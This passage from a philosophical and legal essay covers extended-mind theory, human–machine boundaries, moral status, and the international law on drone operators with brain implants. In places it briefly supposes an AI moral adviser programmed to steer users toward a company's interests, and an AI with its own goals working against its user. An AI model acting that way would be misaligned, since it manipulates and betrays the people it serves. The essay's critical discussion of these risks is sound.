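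The human doesn't have to be at the centre of an extended system. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges Clark's view that the living organism remains the core of such a system, and discusses systems in which people extend a machine's thinking. Sparrow and Henschke's minotaurs, in which an AI chooses the targets and soldiers carry out its decisions, could be an example.

#### Trusting it too much

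For a person using AI, automatic acceptance is the most awkward of Clark and Chalmers's conditions. Otto trusts what he reads in his notebook without checking it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that nobody should treat a language model this way, because automatic acceptance is the main way teams of people and AI fail. A person who uses a model well is therefore consulting it, not extending her mind. Strangely, this means the same chatbot could be part of a careless user's mind but not a careful one's.

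*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) argues the opposite, using different criteria. It counts an AI as part of someone's thinking if the two adapt to each other, the AI does the same job as the mental process, and the two are causally coupled. An assistant that had learned to arrange a woman's week just as she would might meet these criteria. Anyone who denies that it is part of her mind has to reject functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, or name something that the assistant lacks.

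A machine that forms part of someone's mind might still serve someone else's interests. Erler and Müller imagine Theodore, who has an AI moral adviser on his phone and always follows its advice without hesitation. Under Clark's conditions, the adviser's ethical reasoning is arguably Theodore's own. But Erler and Müller also warn that a company could program an adviser to steer users towards whatever suits the company. If the adviser is part of Theodore's mind, it is hard to say the company has misled him, because he seems to have reached the conclusion himself.

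The condition about past acceptance would solve this problem, because Theodore never knowingly accepted the company's bias, so the bias wouldn't be his. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe a false entry that someone else put in his notebook, but they don't answer. Without the condition, a company could give its customers new beliefs by updating its software. That seems a good reason to keep the condition, at least for anything that other people can edit.

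#### An AI with its own goals

In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) discuss AI "extenders", which carry out part of a person's thinking but aren't autonomous. One of their examples is a taxi driver who always follows her navigation app and could hardly find her way without it. They write such a person as A[E], a single agent with an extender. A person who works with an autonomous AI is A+E, two agents who cooperate.

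An AI that pursues its own goals seems to be a second agent, however closely it is connected to a person's brain. Clark and Chalmers allow that another thinker can hold part of a person's mind. In an unusually interdependent couple, they say, one partner's memory might do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. But the couple are still two people, who can want different things and separate.

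A system with its own goals, or with another owner, could therefore meet the conditions of availability and trust and still work against its user. So the extended mind thesis doesn't support the claim that merging would end the rivalry between people and AI. If the drone operator's copilot has a different goal from hers, calling it part of her mind moves the conflict inside her mind without resolving it.

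The theory is more useful for deciding what people can demand from whoever runs the system. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that when an institution restricts an AI, users may experience this as a restriction on how they think. Even if the AI only supports their thinking from outside, an institution that keeps disrupting that support should have a justification proportionate to what it cuts off. This standard is sensible, partly because it protects Leggett and Otto without first requiring everyone to agree on what is literally part of them.

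### Was the boundary ever natural?

The feminist scholar Donna Haraway rejected the search for a natural boundary in her *Cyborg Manifesto* of 1985. She wrote that modern medicine is already full of cyborgs, that biology had worn away the line between humans and other animals, and that the distinction between organisms and machines was "leaky". She was writing about politics as much as technology. For instance, she thought that women's movements had constructed "women's experience" as well as discovered it, and that this didn't make it any less important.

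The strongest version of this argument is about who draws the line and why. People have always depended on tools, clothes and cooked food, so there was never a pure human for machines to contaminate. But the idea of who counts as human has changed. Those in power have repeatedly described slaves, women and disabled people as less than fully human, and claimed that this was a fact of nature. Anyone who now proposes a natural boundary between humans and cyborgs should have to explain how it differs from those earlier ones.

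The philosopher Pessin (2026) makes the best defence of human distinctiveness, and it doesn't require a pure human either. She argues that much of what people value depends on human life being "slow and small". People get to know one another gradually, live for a limited time and can have only so many friends. An inside joke stops being one when millions of strangers share it, and forgiveness means little to someone who never knows anybody well enough to be hurt. She expects a "Cyborg Slide" over the next ten years, in which people gain abilities and lose access to experiences like these.

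This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to merge with machines to keep pace with AI. If the drone operator thought a thousand times faster than her friends, a reply that took them ten seconds would feel to her like nearly three hours. She could perhaps slow herself down for the evening, as a parent does with a small child, but the friendship would be different.

The argument works much less well for drawing a general boundary. Pessin accepts that human stories survived the change from horses to cars and aircraft, and it is hard to know beforehand which change will be too much. Someone with a pacemaker or a speech implant loses nothing that Pessin wants to protect, and a paralysed man who can talk again has regained a good deal of it. Pessin recommends asking what each enhancement would improve and what it might take away without people noticing.

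Haraway and Pessin can both be right. There may be no natural line between humans and machines, but people may still have good reasons to protect a way of life that machines could displace.

#### Vague and absent boundaries

A boundary can exist even if nobody can say exactly where it is. No one can name the second when dusk becomes night, but noon is still clearly day. Clark and Chalmers say of their own thesis that in some intermediate cases there may be no definite answer to whether a person has a belief, but that this doesn't make the central cases unclear. A woman with a pacemaker is clearly human and a vacuum cleaner is clearly a machine, whatever anyone decides about the operator's stage 3 implant.

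Some cases seem puzzling because "human" has two meanings, not because they are borderline. The neurons in the dish are entirely human tissue, but they clearly aren't a human being. When a decision needs a precise line, people can choose one for the purpose, as they do with the voting age, without believing that a person's judgement changes on her eighteenth birthday.

### Which difference matters morally?

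A being has moral status if how others treat it matters for the being's own sake. The drone has none, so smashing it may wrong its owner but not the drone. The operator has full moral status, and the question is whether she could lose it, gain more of it, or share her head with something else that has it.

Philosophers have based moral status on the capacity to suffer, the capacity to reason, and membership of the human species, among other things. At stages 2 and 3 the operator has all three, so she keeps her full moral status whichever account is correct. At stage 4 the accounts could lead to different conclusions. If the artificial parts supported no experience, she would be unable to suffer, although she would still reason and still ask people not to hurt her. Nobody could check whether she had experiences, so it would be safest to keep treating her as a full person. Doing so by mistake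 would do little harm compared with mistreating someone who could suffer.

Moral status is different from moral agency, the ability to answer for one's actions. A baby has moral status even though it isn't responsible for anything. Telakivi and colleagues say that a moral agent must be able to choose freely, weigh moral reasons and act on them. They imagine a woman called Mari, whose psychiatric condition makes her so impulsive that she can't choose freely in some matters. A smart shirt improves her impulse control enough that she can. If the shirt's battery ran out, people would have reason to stop blaming her for what she did, but no reason to care less about what happened to her.

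#### Could enhancement raise someone's status?

The philosopher Allen Buchanan has discussed "post-persons", beings whose moral status would be higher than that of people today. Most people think a human matters more than a mouse, largely because humans have mental abilities that mice lack. By the same reasoning, a being whose abilities exceeded ours by as much as ours exceed a mouse's might matter more than we do.

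Greater ability doesn't raise anyone's moral status among people today. A brilliant physicist has no stronger right to life than her neighbour. This suggests that moral status depends on passing a threshold, such as being able to reason about what to do, and that everyone past it is equal. If so, an implant that doubled a person's memory wouldn't raise her status, because she had already passed the threshold.

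There may be a second threshold of moral status that nobody has reached. This is hard to rule out, because a mouse couldn't have predicted that making promises would matter. But nobody has identified an ability that would plausibly take someone past such a threshold, and being cleverer or faster looks like more of what people already have. An enhanced person might have more to lose without having higher moral status. If she could expect another 500 good years, she would lose more by dying tomorrow than most people would, but that wouldn't entitle her to treat their lives as worth less than hers.

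Even if post-persons were possible, they wouldn't lower anyone else's moral status. People would have the same claim not to be killed or enslaved as they have today. The more immediate danger is that people rich enough to buy enhancements will wrongly believe they have risen above everyone else and act accordingly, which could happen even if no one ever became a post-person.

#### Could the machine have interests of its own?

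Nothing suggests that a pacemaker has interests, or that a decoder that turns brain signals into cursor movements does. Patients and doctors can switch these devices off without asking whether doing so is bad for them as devices. If a device counts as part of someone's mind, damaging it is wrong because it harms that person.

An AI copilot built on a large language model is a less obvious case. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) asks whether such models have beliefs, desires and intentions by examining whether they represent the world internally and are disposed to act. It argues that they satisfy key parts of several theories of representation. Representing the world wouldn't by itself give a copilot interests. A map represents a city, but nothing is good or bad for the map. To have interests, a being must be able to fare well or badly, which may require desires,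 feelings or both.

If a future copilot had interests of its own, the operator could no longer treat it as just a part of herself. Updating it might harm it, and removing it might kill it. She would have a strong claim to decide what stays in her body, but her employer would have put a second being there that had no say in the matter and has nowhere else to live. An employer can avoid this by not implanting any system that might have interests. If the operator needs such a system's help, it can stay on a server and talk to her through the headset.

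## Does the law treat an augmented soldier as a person or a weapon?

Most of the lawyers who have studied the question think that an augmented soldier is still a person, which gives her rights that a weapon doesn't have. States may ban, seize and destroy weapons. An enemy may attack a soldier while she fights, but she has a right to protection and medical care once she is wounded or captured. The lawyers disagree about whether a soldier with an implant in her head is also part of a weapon system, which affects what her own side must test and what an enemy may do to the implant.

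### The soldier, the implant or both?

The main rule on new weapons is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. When a state that has joined the protocol develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

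*Soldier 2.0* (Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner, 2016) defines a weapon as something used in combat that can injure or kill people, or damage or destroy objects. "Means of warfare" is broader and includes weapon systems and equipment used directly to deliver force. Methods of warfare are the ways armed forces fight, such as bombing.

They conclude that an augmented soldier isn't a weapon, though her augmentation might be. An artificial arm with a built-in stun gun is a weapon, but a drug that keeps her awake isn't, because it does nothing to the enemy. An implant that operates armed drones is a means of warfare because it is part of a system for attacking. On this view, the operator herself doesn't need a review, but her stage 2 implant, which reads her commands, does if her drones are armed.

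Luke Chircop and Rain Liivoja likewise wrote in 2018 that an augmented soldier is not a weapon as long as she can exercise free will. Their one exception, quoted in Moulin's *No More Humans?*, is a soldier whom technology has turned into an automaton or "a remotely controlled biological avatar". But they think implanted electrodes connect an augmented soldier to the weapon system so closely that she becomes part of a means of warfare.

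In *Merging man and machine*, Koecke (2025) agrees with Chircop and Liivoja. Unlike a rifle, which anyone can fire, a weapon controlled by an implant fires only on a signal from one particular brain, so that brain functions as a component of the weapon. Koecke concludes that the operator is both a combatant and a means of warfare.

Classifying a soldier as part of a weapon system is less alarming than it sounds. The Pentagon's definition of a weapon system already includes the personnel needed to run it, and no one takes this to mean that an army may kill a captured tank driver because it may destroy the tank. Including the operator would also require reviewers to test her and the implant together, which is useful because a decoder that works well with one brain may misread another. But reviewers could do the same under Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner's simpler classification, which avoids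 describing a person as equipment.

*Enhanced Warfighters* (Lin, Mehlman and Abney, 2013) suggests calling all human soldiers weapons, because it is hard to say where on the spectrum from human to robot a cyborg would become one. But that difficulty is a poor reason to classify every soldier as a weapon. Sharp (2022) argues that a person working with a BCI could count as a weapon capable of an "armed attack", the kind of attack that entitles a state to defend itself by force.

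Governments don't agree on a definition of "means" either. According to Moulin, Britain treats "means" and "weapons" as similar terms, while Germany and the United States define "means" more broadly, so the same implant might need a review in one country but not in another. In *Means Methods and Machines*, Mahaseth (2026) still asks how Article 36 applies to an instrument that is partly human.

### What would a review look for?

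Koecke applies the review to two hypothetical implants that control a machine gun on an unmanned vehicle. With the first, a soldier fires by imagining pushing a button. Koecke considers this lawful because the soldier can hesitate and look again, like any other soldier.

The second implant fires without the soldier deciding to. He sees a rapid series of pictures of the vehicle's surroundings, and his brain responds to a target within about 250 to 500 milliseconds, before he is aware of having seen it. The implant detects that response and fires. He can disconnect from the system at any time, but he can't veto a particular shot. Koecke cites a 2017 study in which people were shown pictures in this way and had to engage figures with guns and spare those without. The median error rates were between 5 and 12 per cent, depending on the set-up.

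An attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Koecke argues that a soldier can't reliably do either before he is conscious of the target, and concludes that the second implant is unlawful.

A supporter could reply that soldiers who have time to think also make mistakes. If tests showed that a soldier's instant responses nearly always matched his considered judgement, the implant might be as predictable as he is. Koecke rejects this because tests can't rule out unlawful shots that the soldier would have prevented under conscious control. Koecke's objection seems right for attacks on people, where the implant would save only a fraction of a second. It is less convincing for shooting down incoming missiles, where a fraction of a second may matter and the target is never a civilian.

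The operator's stage 3 implant adjusts her attention and doesn't fire anything. If it only kept her awake, it would resemble the drug, which isn't a weapon. But if it also influenced which vehicles she noticed, it would be helping to choose targets, and her employer should have it reviewed.

### The implant misreads a signal

Suppose the operator's stage 2 implant also lets her fire a missile by imagining that she presses a button. She is watching a van and waiting for permission to attack. She pictures herself pressing the button, as a driver at a red light might think about the accelerator. The implant treats this as a command and fires the missile, killing four civilians.

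#### The operator

If a soldier's implant misreads a signal and fires her weapon, prosecutors at the International Criminal Court (ICC) would generally have to prove intent and knowledge to convict her of a war crime. They would have to show that she meant to fire, and that she either meant to kill civilians or knew their deaths would follow in the ordinary course of events. She didn't mean to fire, so she isn't guilty. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner expect a soldier whose implant had been hacked to have a defence similar to automatism, which covers involuntary movements. The same reasoning seems to apply to a misread signal.

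The evidence might still look bad for her. The log would show a command to fire and a matching brain signal. She normally gives the command by imagining a press, so the recording might not show whether she meant it this time. The prosecution would have to prove that she did, but the court might have little besides her word as evidence that she didn't.

The operator could also have broken military rules without committing a war crime. In 2002 an American F-16 pilot bombed Canadian troops on a firing exercise at Tarnak Farm in Afghanistan, killing four and wounding eight. He and another pilot argued that their superiors had told them to take amphetamines. The defence failed, and the authorities held both men responsible for breaking procedures and the rules of engagement. Similarly, a military court could punish the operator for negligence if she had ignored a warning to recalibrate her implant.

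#### The commander

A commander can be criminally responsible for his subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But this rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and the operator did not, so prosecutors would have to charge the commander for his own decisions.

What he knew about the error rate would therefore be crucial. If tests had shown that the implant fired without a command on most missions, and he sent her over a crowded market anyway, he knew roughly what would happen. If they had shown one false command in 10,000, taking that risk would probably not be enough for a war crime. He might still have neglected his duty if he never asked for the error rate.

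#### The maker

The ICC tries only individuals, so the victims' families would probably have to sue the maker for damages. They would need to show that the implant was defective or the company was careless, and that this caused the deaths. Suppose the company designed the decoder, an army technician calibrated it that morning, and the operator's brain signals had drifted by the afternoon. The company could blame the technician, and the army could blame the company.

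American law adds another obstacle. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter co-pilot sued the manufacturer because his son had drowned behind an escape hatch that opened outwards. The Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers only it knew about. A contractor that hid bad test results would lose this defence, but one that reported them to the Pentagon might keep it, even if the Pentagon went ahead with the design.

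#### The state

A state is responsible for its soldiers' official acts even when they disobey orders, and usually nobody has to prove that the state had a guilty mind. But Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner point out that whether the state has broken a particular rule can depend on what its soldiers intended or knew. If the army had tested the implant thoroughly and taken every feasible precaution, the deaths might be an accident that broke no rule.

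The law might therefore hold nobody responsible, even if someone deserved moral blame. That is sometimes acceptable, as when an ordinary missile goes astray because of a fault no one could have found. It is much harder to accept when the operator, the commander and the company were each a little careless, but none enough to be liable.

States could narrow the gap by requiring a named officer to accept the implant's tested error rate before anyone uses it, and by compensating victims without proof of fault. The implant could also require a second, different signal before firing, which would prevent many such accidents and make the log better evidence of what the operator wanted.

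### Captured while the implant is transmitting

Drone operators usually work far from the enemy, but enemy troops could overrun an operator's base and capture her while her implant is still transmitting.

Until then, they may attack both her and the implant. It is less clear whether they may use a weapon that overloads the implant and damages her brain. International law bans weapons that cause more suffering than a legitimate military aim requires. It generally permits worse injuries from weapons designed to destroy equipment, such as anti-tank shells, because destroying a tank brings a large military advantage. If the implant counts as separate equipment, an enemy could argue that her brain damage is incidental, like the injuries of a tank's crew.

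Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner suggest that a weapon causing permanent brain damage might belong in the same category as blinding lasers, which states banned before any army had fielded them. But they accept that such a weapon could be lawful if there were no other way to stop an augmented soldier. The laser ban protects only unenhanced eyes, so it would probably not cover a soldier with an optical implant.

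Shereshevsky expects more arguments for treating enhanced soldiers differently, and compares these arguments to British delegate John Ardagh's claim at the 1899 Hague peace conference that "savage" enemies did not deserve the same treatment as civilised ones. The comparison is a useful warning, because stopping an enhanced soldier may require a different weapon, but having an implant doesn't make her suffer less.

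#### May her captors remove it?

Once she is a prisoner of war, her captors may take her military equipment but must generally let her keep her personal belongings. They could confiscate a headset, but they can't take an implant without operating on her. Additional Protocol I prohibits any medical procedure that a prisoner's health doesn't warrant, so they may not remove the implant for security reasons, such as to stop a radio signal. She can also refuse surgery even if the surgeon thinks it is essential to her survival.

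Her captors may be able to disable the implant. They could keep her in a room that blocks radio signals, take away an external transmitter, or ask her to switch the implant off. For an implant that only reads commands, this is much like unplugging a keyboard. With a stage 3 implant, they should consult a doctor first, because her brain may have come to depend on the stimulation. At stage 4, disabling the artificial parts could kill her, and no security reason would justify that.

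Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner say her captors would have to transfer her to a hospital that could treat her if losing the device put her at risk of serious, permanent harm and the camp couldn't treat her. She wouldn't qualify for early repatriation just because she had gone back to ordinary human abilities.

She is also protected only if she has stopped fighting. Continuing to fly drones by thought from her cell would be a hostile act, and the guards could use necessary force to stop her. She wouldn't be fighting if the implant was only sending out its location automatically.

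The captors might prefer to leave the implant running and use it to get information. The Third Geneva Convention forbids coercing prisoners for information. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner think it would even be illegal to raise a prisoner's level of oxytocin, a hormone linked to social bonding, so that she trusted her captors more. Decoding her brain signals against her will looks at least as bad, because she could no longer choose to stay silent.

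### Can a soldier refuse?

Soldiers accept some limits on their rights when they enlist, but they remain people with human rights, and a device in the body doesn't change that. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner point out that the European Court of Human Rights has heard complaints from one person with a pacemaker and another with artificial forearms, and treated both as having the same rights as anyone else.

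International law forbids medical experiments without free consent, even in wartime. No regulator has approved a brain implant to make a healthy operator better at her job, so such an implant would be experimental and she would have a strong right to refuse it. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner think this right would weaken once a regulator had approved the device, because armies can add approved medicines to their routine preparations, as they do with vaccines. But an implant is harder to justify than a vaccine because it requires brain surgery, its effects may be irreversible, and it would serve the mission more than the operator's health.

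A soldier who refuses may also lose her job. In 2003 about 40 Australian servicemen and women refused anthrax vaccinations on their way to the Middle East. Their commanders sent them home without punishing them, but some other countries have disciplined soldiers for refusing. The US Air Force had pilots sign a consent form stating that taking Dexedrine, an amphetamine, was voluntary but that anyone who refused might be grounded.

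A choice can still be free when refusing has consequences. A pilot who needs glasses but won't wear them can't fly, and few people would call that coercion. The same reasoning applies to an implant only if the job requires it. In that case, the employer can offer another post at the same rank and pay to an operator who refuses. Otherwise, grounding her is a way of forcing her to agree. She should also be able to discuss the operation with a doctor who doesn't report to her commander.

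American soldiers have had little chance of compensation when military experiments on them go wrong. In 1958 the army secretly gave LSD to a sergeant, James Stanley, to study its effects. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't sue for damages, because his injuries arose from his military service.

### What happens when she leaves?

Most soldiers eventually become civilians, so Lin, Mehlman and Abney ask whether enhancements should have to be temporary or reversible. France's defence ethics committee would rule out any enhancement that interferes with a soldier's return to civilian life. Other countries would have to decide who owns the operator's implant, who maintains it, and whether anyone can make her give it up.

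Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner say that the law on who owns an implant or prosthesis varies between countries. Pacemakers become the patient's property, but an army might reclaim an advanced artificial arm and replace it with a civilian version. They think the replacement should work about as well, and that nobody should have to exchange an arm that can feel for "an inert mechanical claw".

Removing a soldier's brain implant could do much more harm. Her brain may have adapted to it, and she may regard it as part of herself, as Rita Leggett did. Forced removal could therefore violate her right to bodily integrity and, in severe cases, amount to inhuman treatment. Even if the army owns the implant, it shouldn't be able to order her to have it surgically removed when her service ends.

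Owning her device wouldn't be enough for a soldier to keep it working, as users of Argus II discovered. This American implant gave blind people a crude form of sight by stimulating the retina with signals from a camera on a pair of glasses. More than 350 people received one. The maker, Second Sight, stopped producing it in 2019 and almost went out of business the following year. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that the company no longer supported the devices. The implant was useless without the glasses and a processor that the user carried, so a user could lose her artificial sight if a part outside her body broke.

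A government is less likely to go bankrupt than a start-up, but armies cancel programmes and their suppliers can fail. Military secrecy could also prevent a civilian doctor from finding out how the operator's implant works. Before the surgery, the army should promise to maintain the implant for life, or to pay for its removal if she wants that and surgeons think it safe. An independent body could hold the software and technical documents in case the supplier closes. The army should also give up remote access when she leaves, so that it can't read or adjust a civilian's brain.

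### Do the new rules on neural data cover soldiers?

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology that includes protections for neural data, which is information recorded from the brain or the rest of the nervous system. It covers devices from design to disposal, so it applies to abandoned implants as well as privacy. The UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) lists military or security use among the risks of misuse. But the recommendation isn't legally binding (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*). A government could apply its principles to the armed forces, but a soldier couldn't sue just because her government had ignored them.

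In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had used one of its headsets. The amendment has no exception for the armed forces, so a Chilean soldier could try to rely on it. But it leaves the detailed conditions to legislation, and a case about a consumer headset doesn't show how judges would treat a military order.

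In the United States, most new protection for neural data comes from the states. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Colorado's law covers neural data only when someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person. The MIND Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how to protect neural data. The Commerce Department has treated BCIs as a security matter, and in 2021 it asked for comments on whether to restrict exports of some of them. Export controls wouldn't protect a soldier who has an implant, even if they kept the technology from a rival.

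The state laws mainly regulate businesses, not the federal armed forces. If the operator lived in California and bought a headset that tracked her attention, she could generally ask the company to delete her data. She would have no such right under state law against the Air Force if it had issued her the headset.
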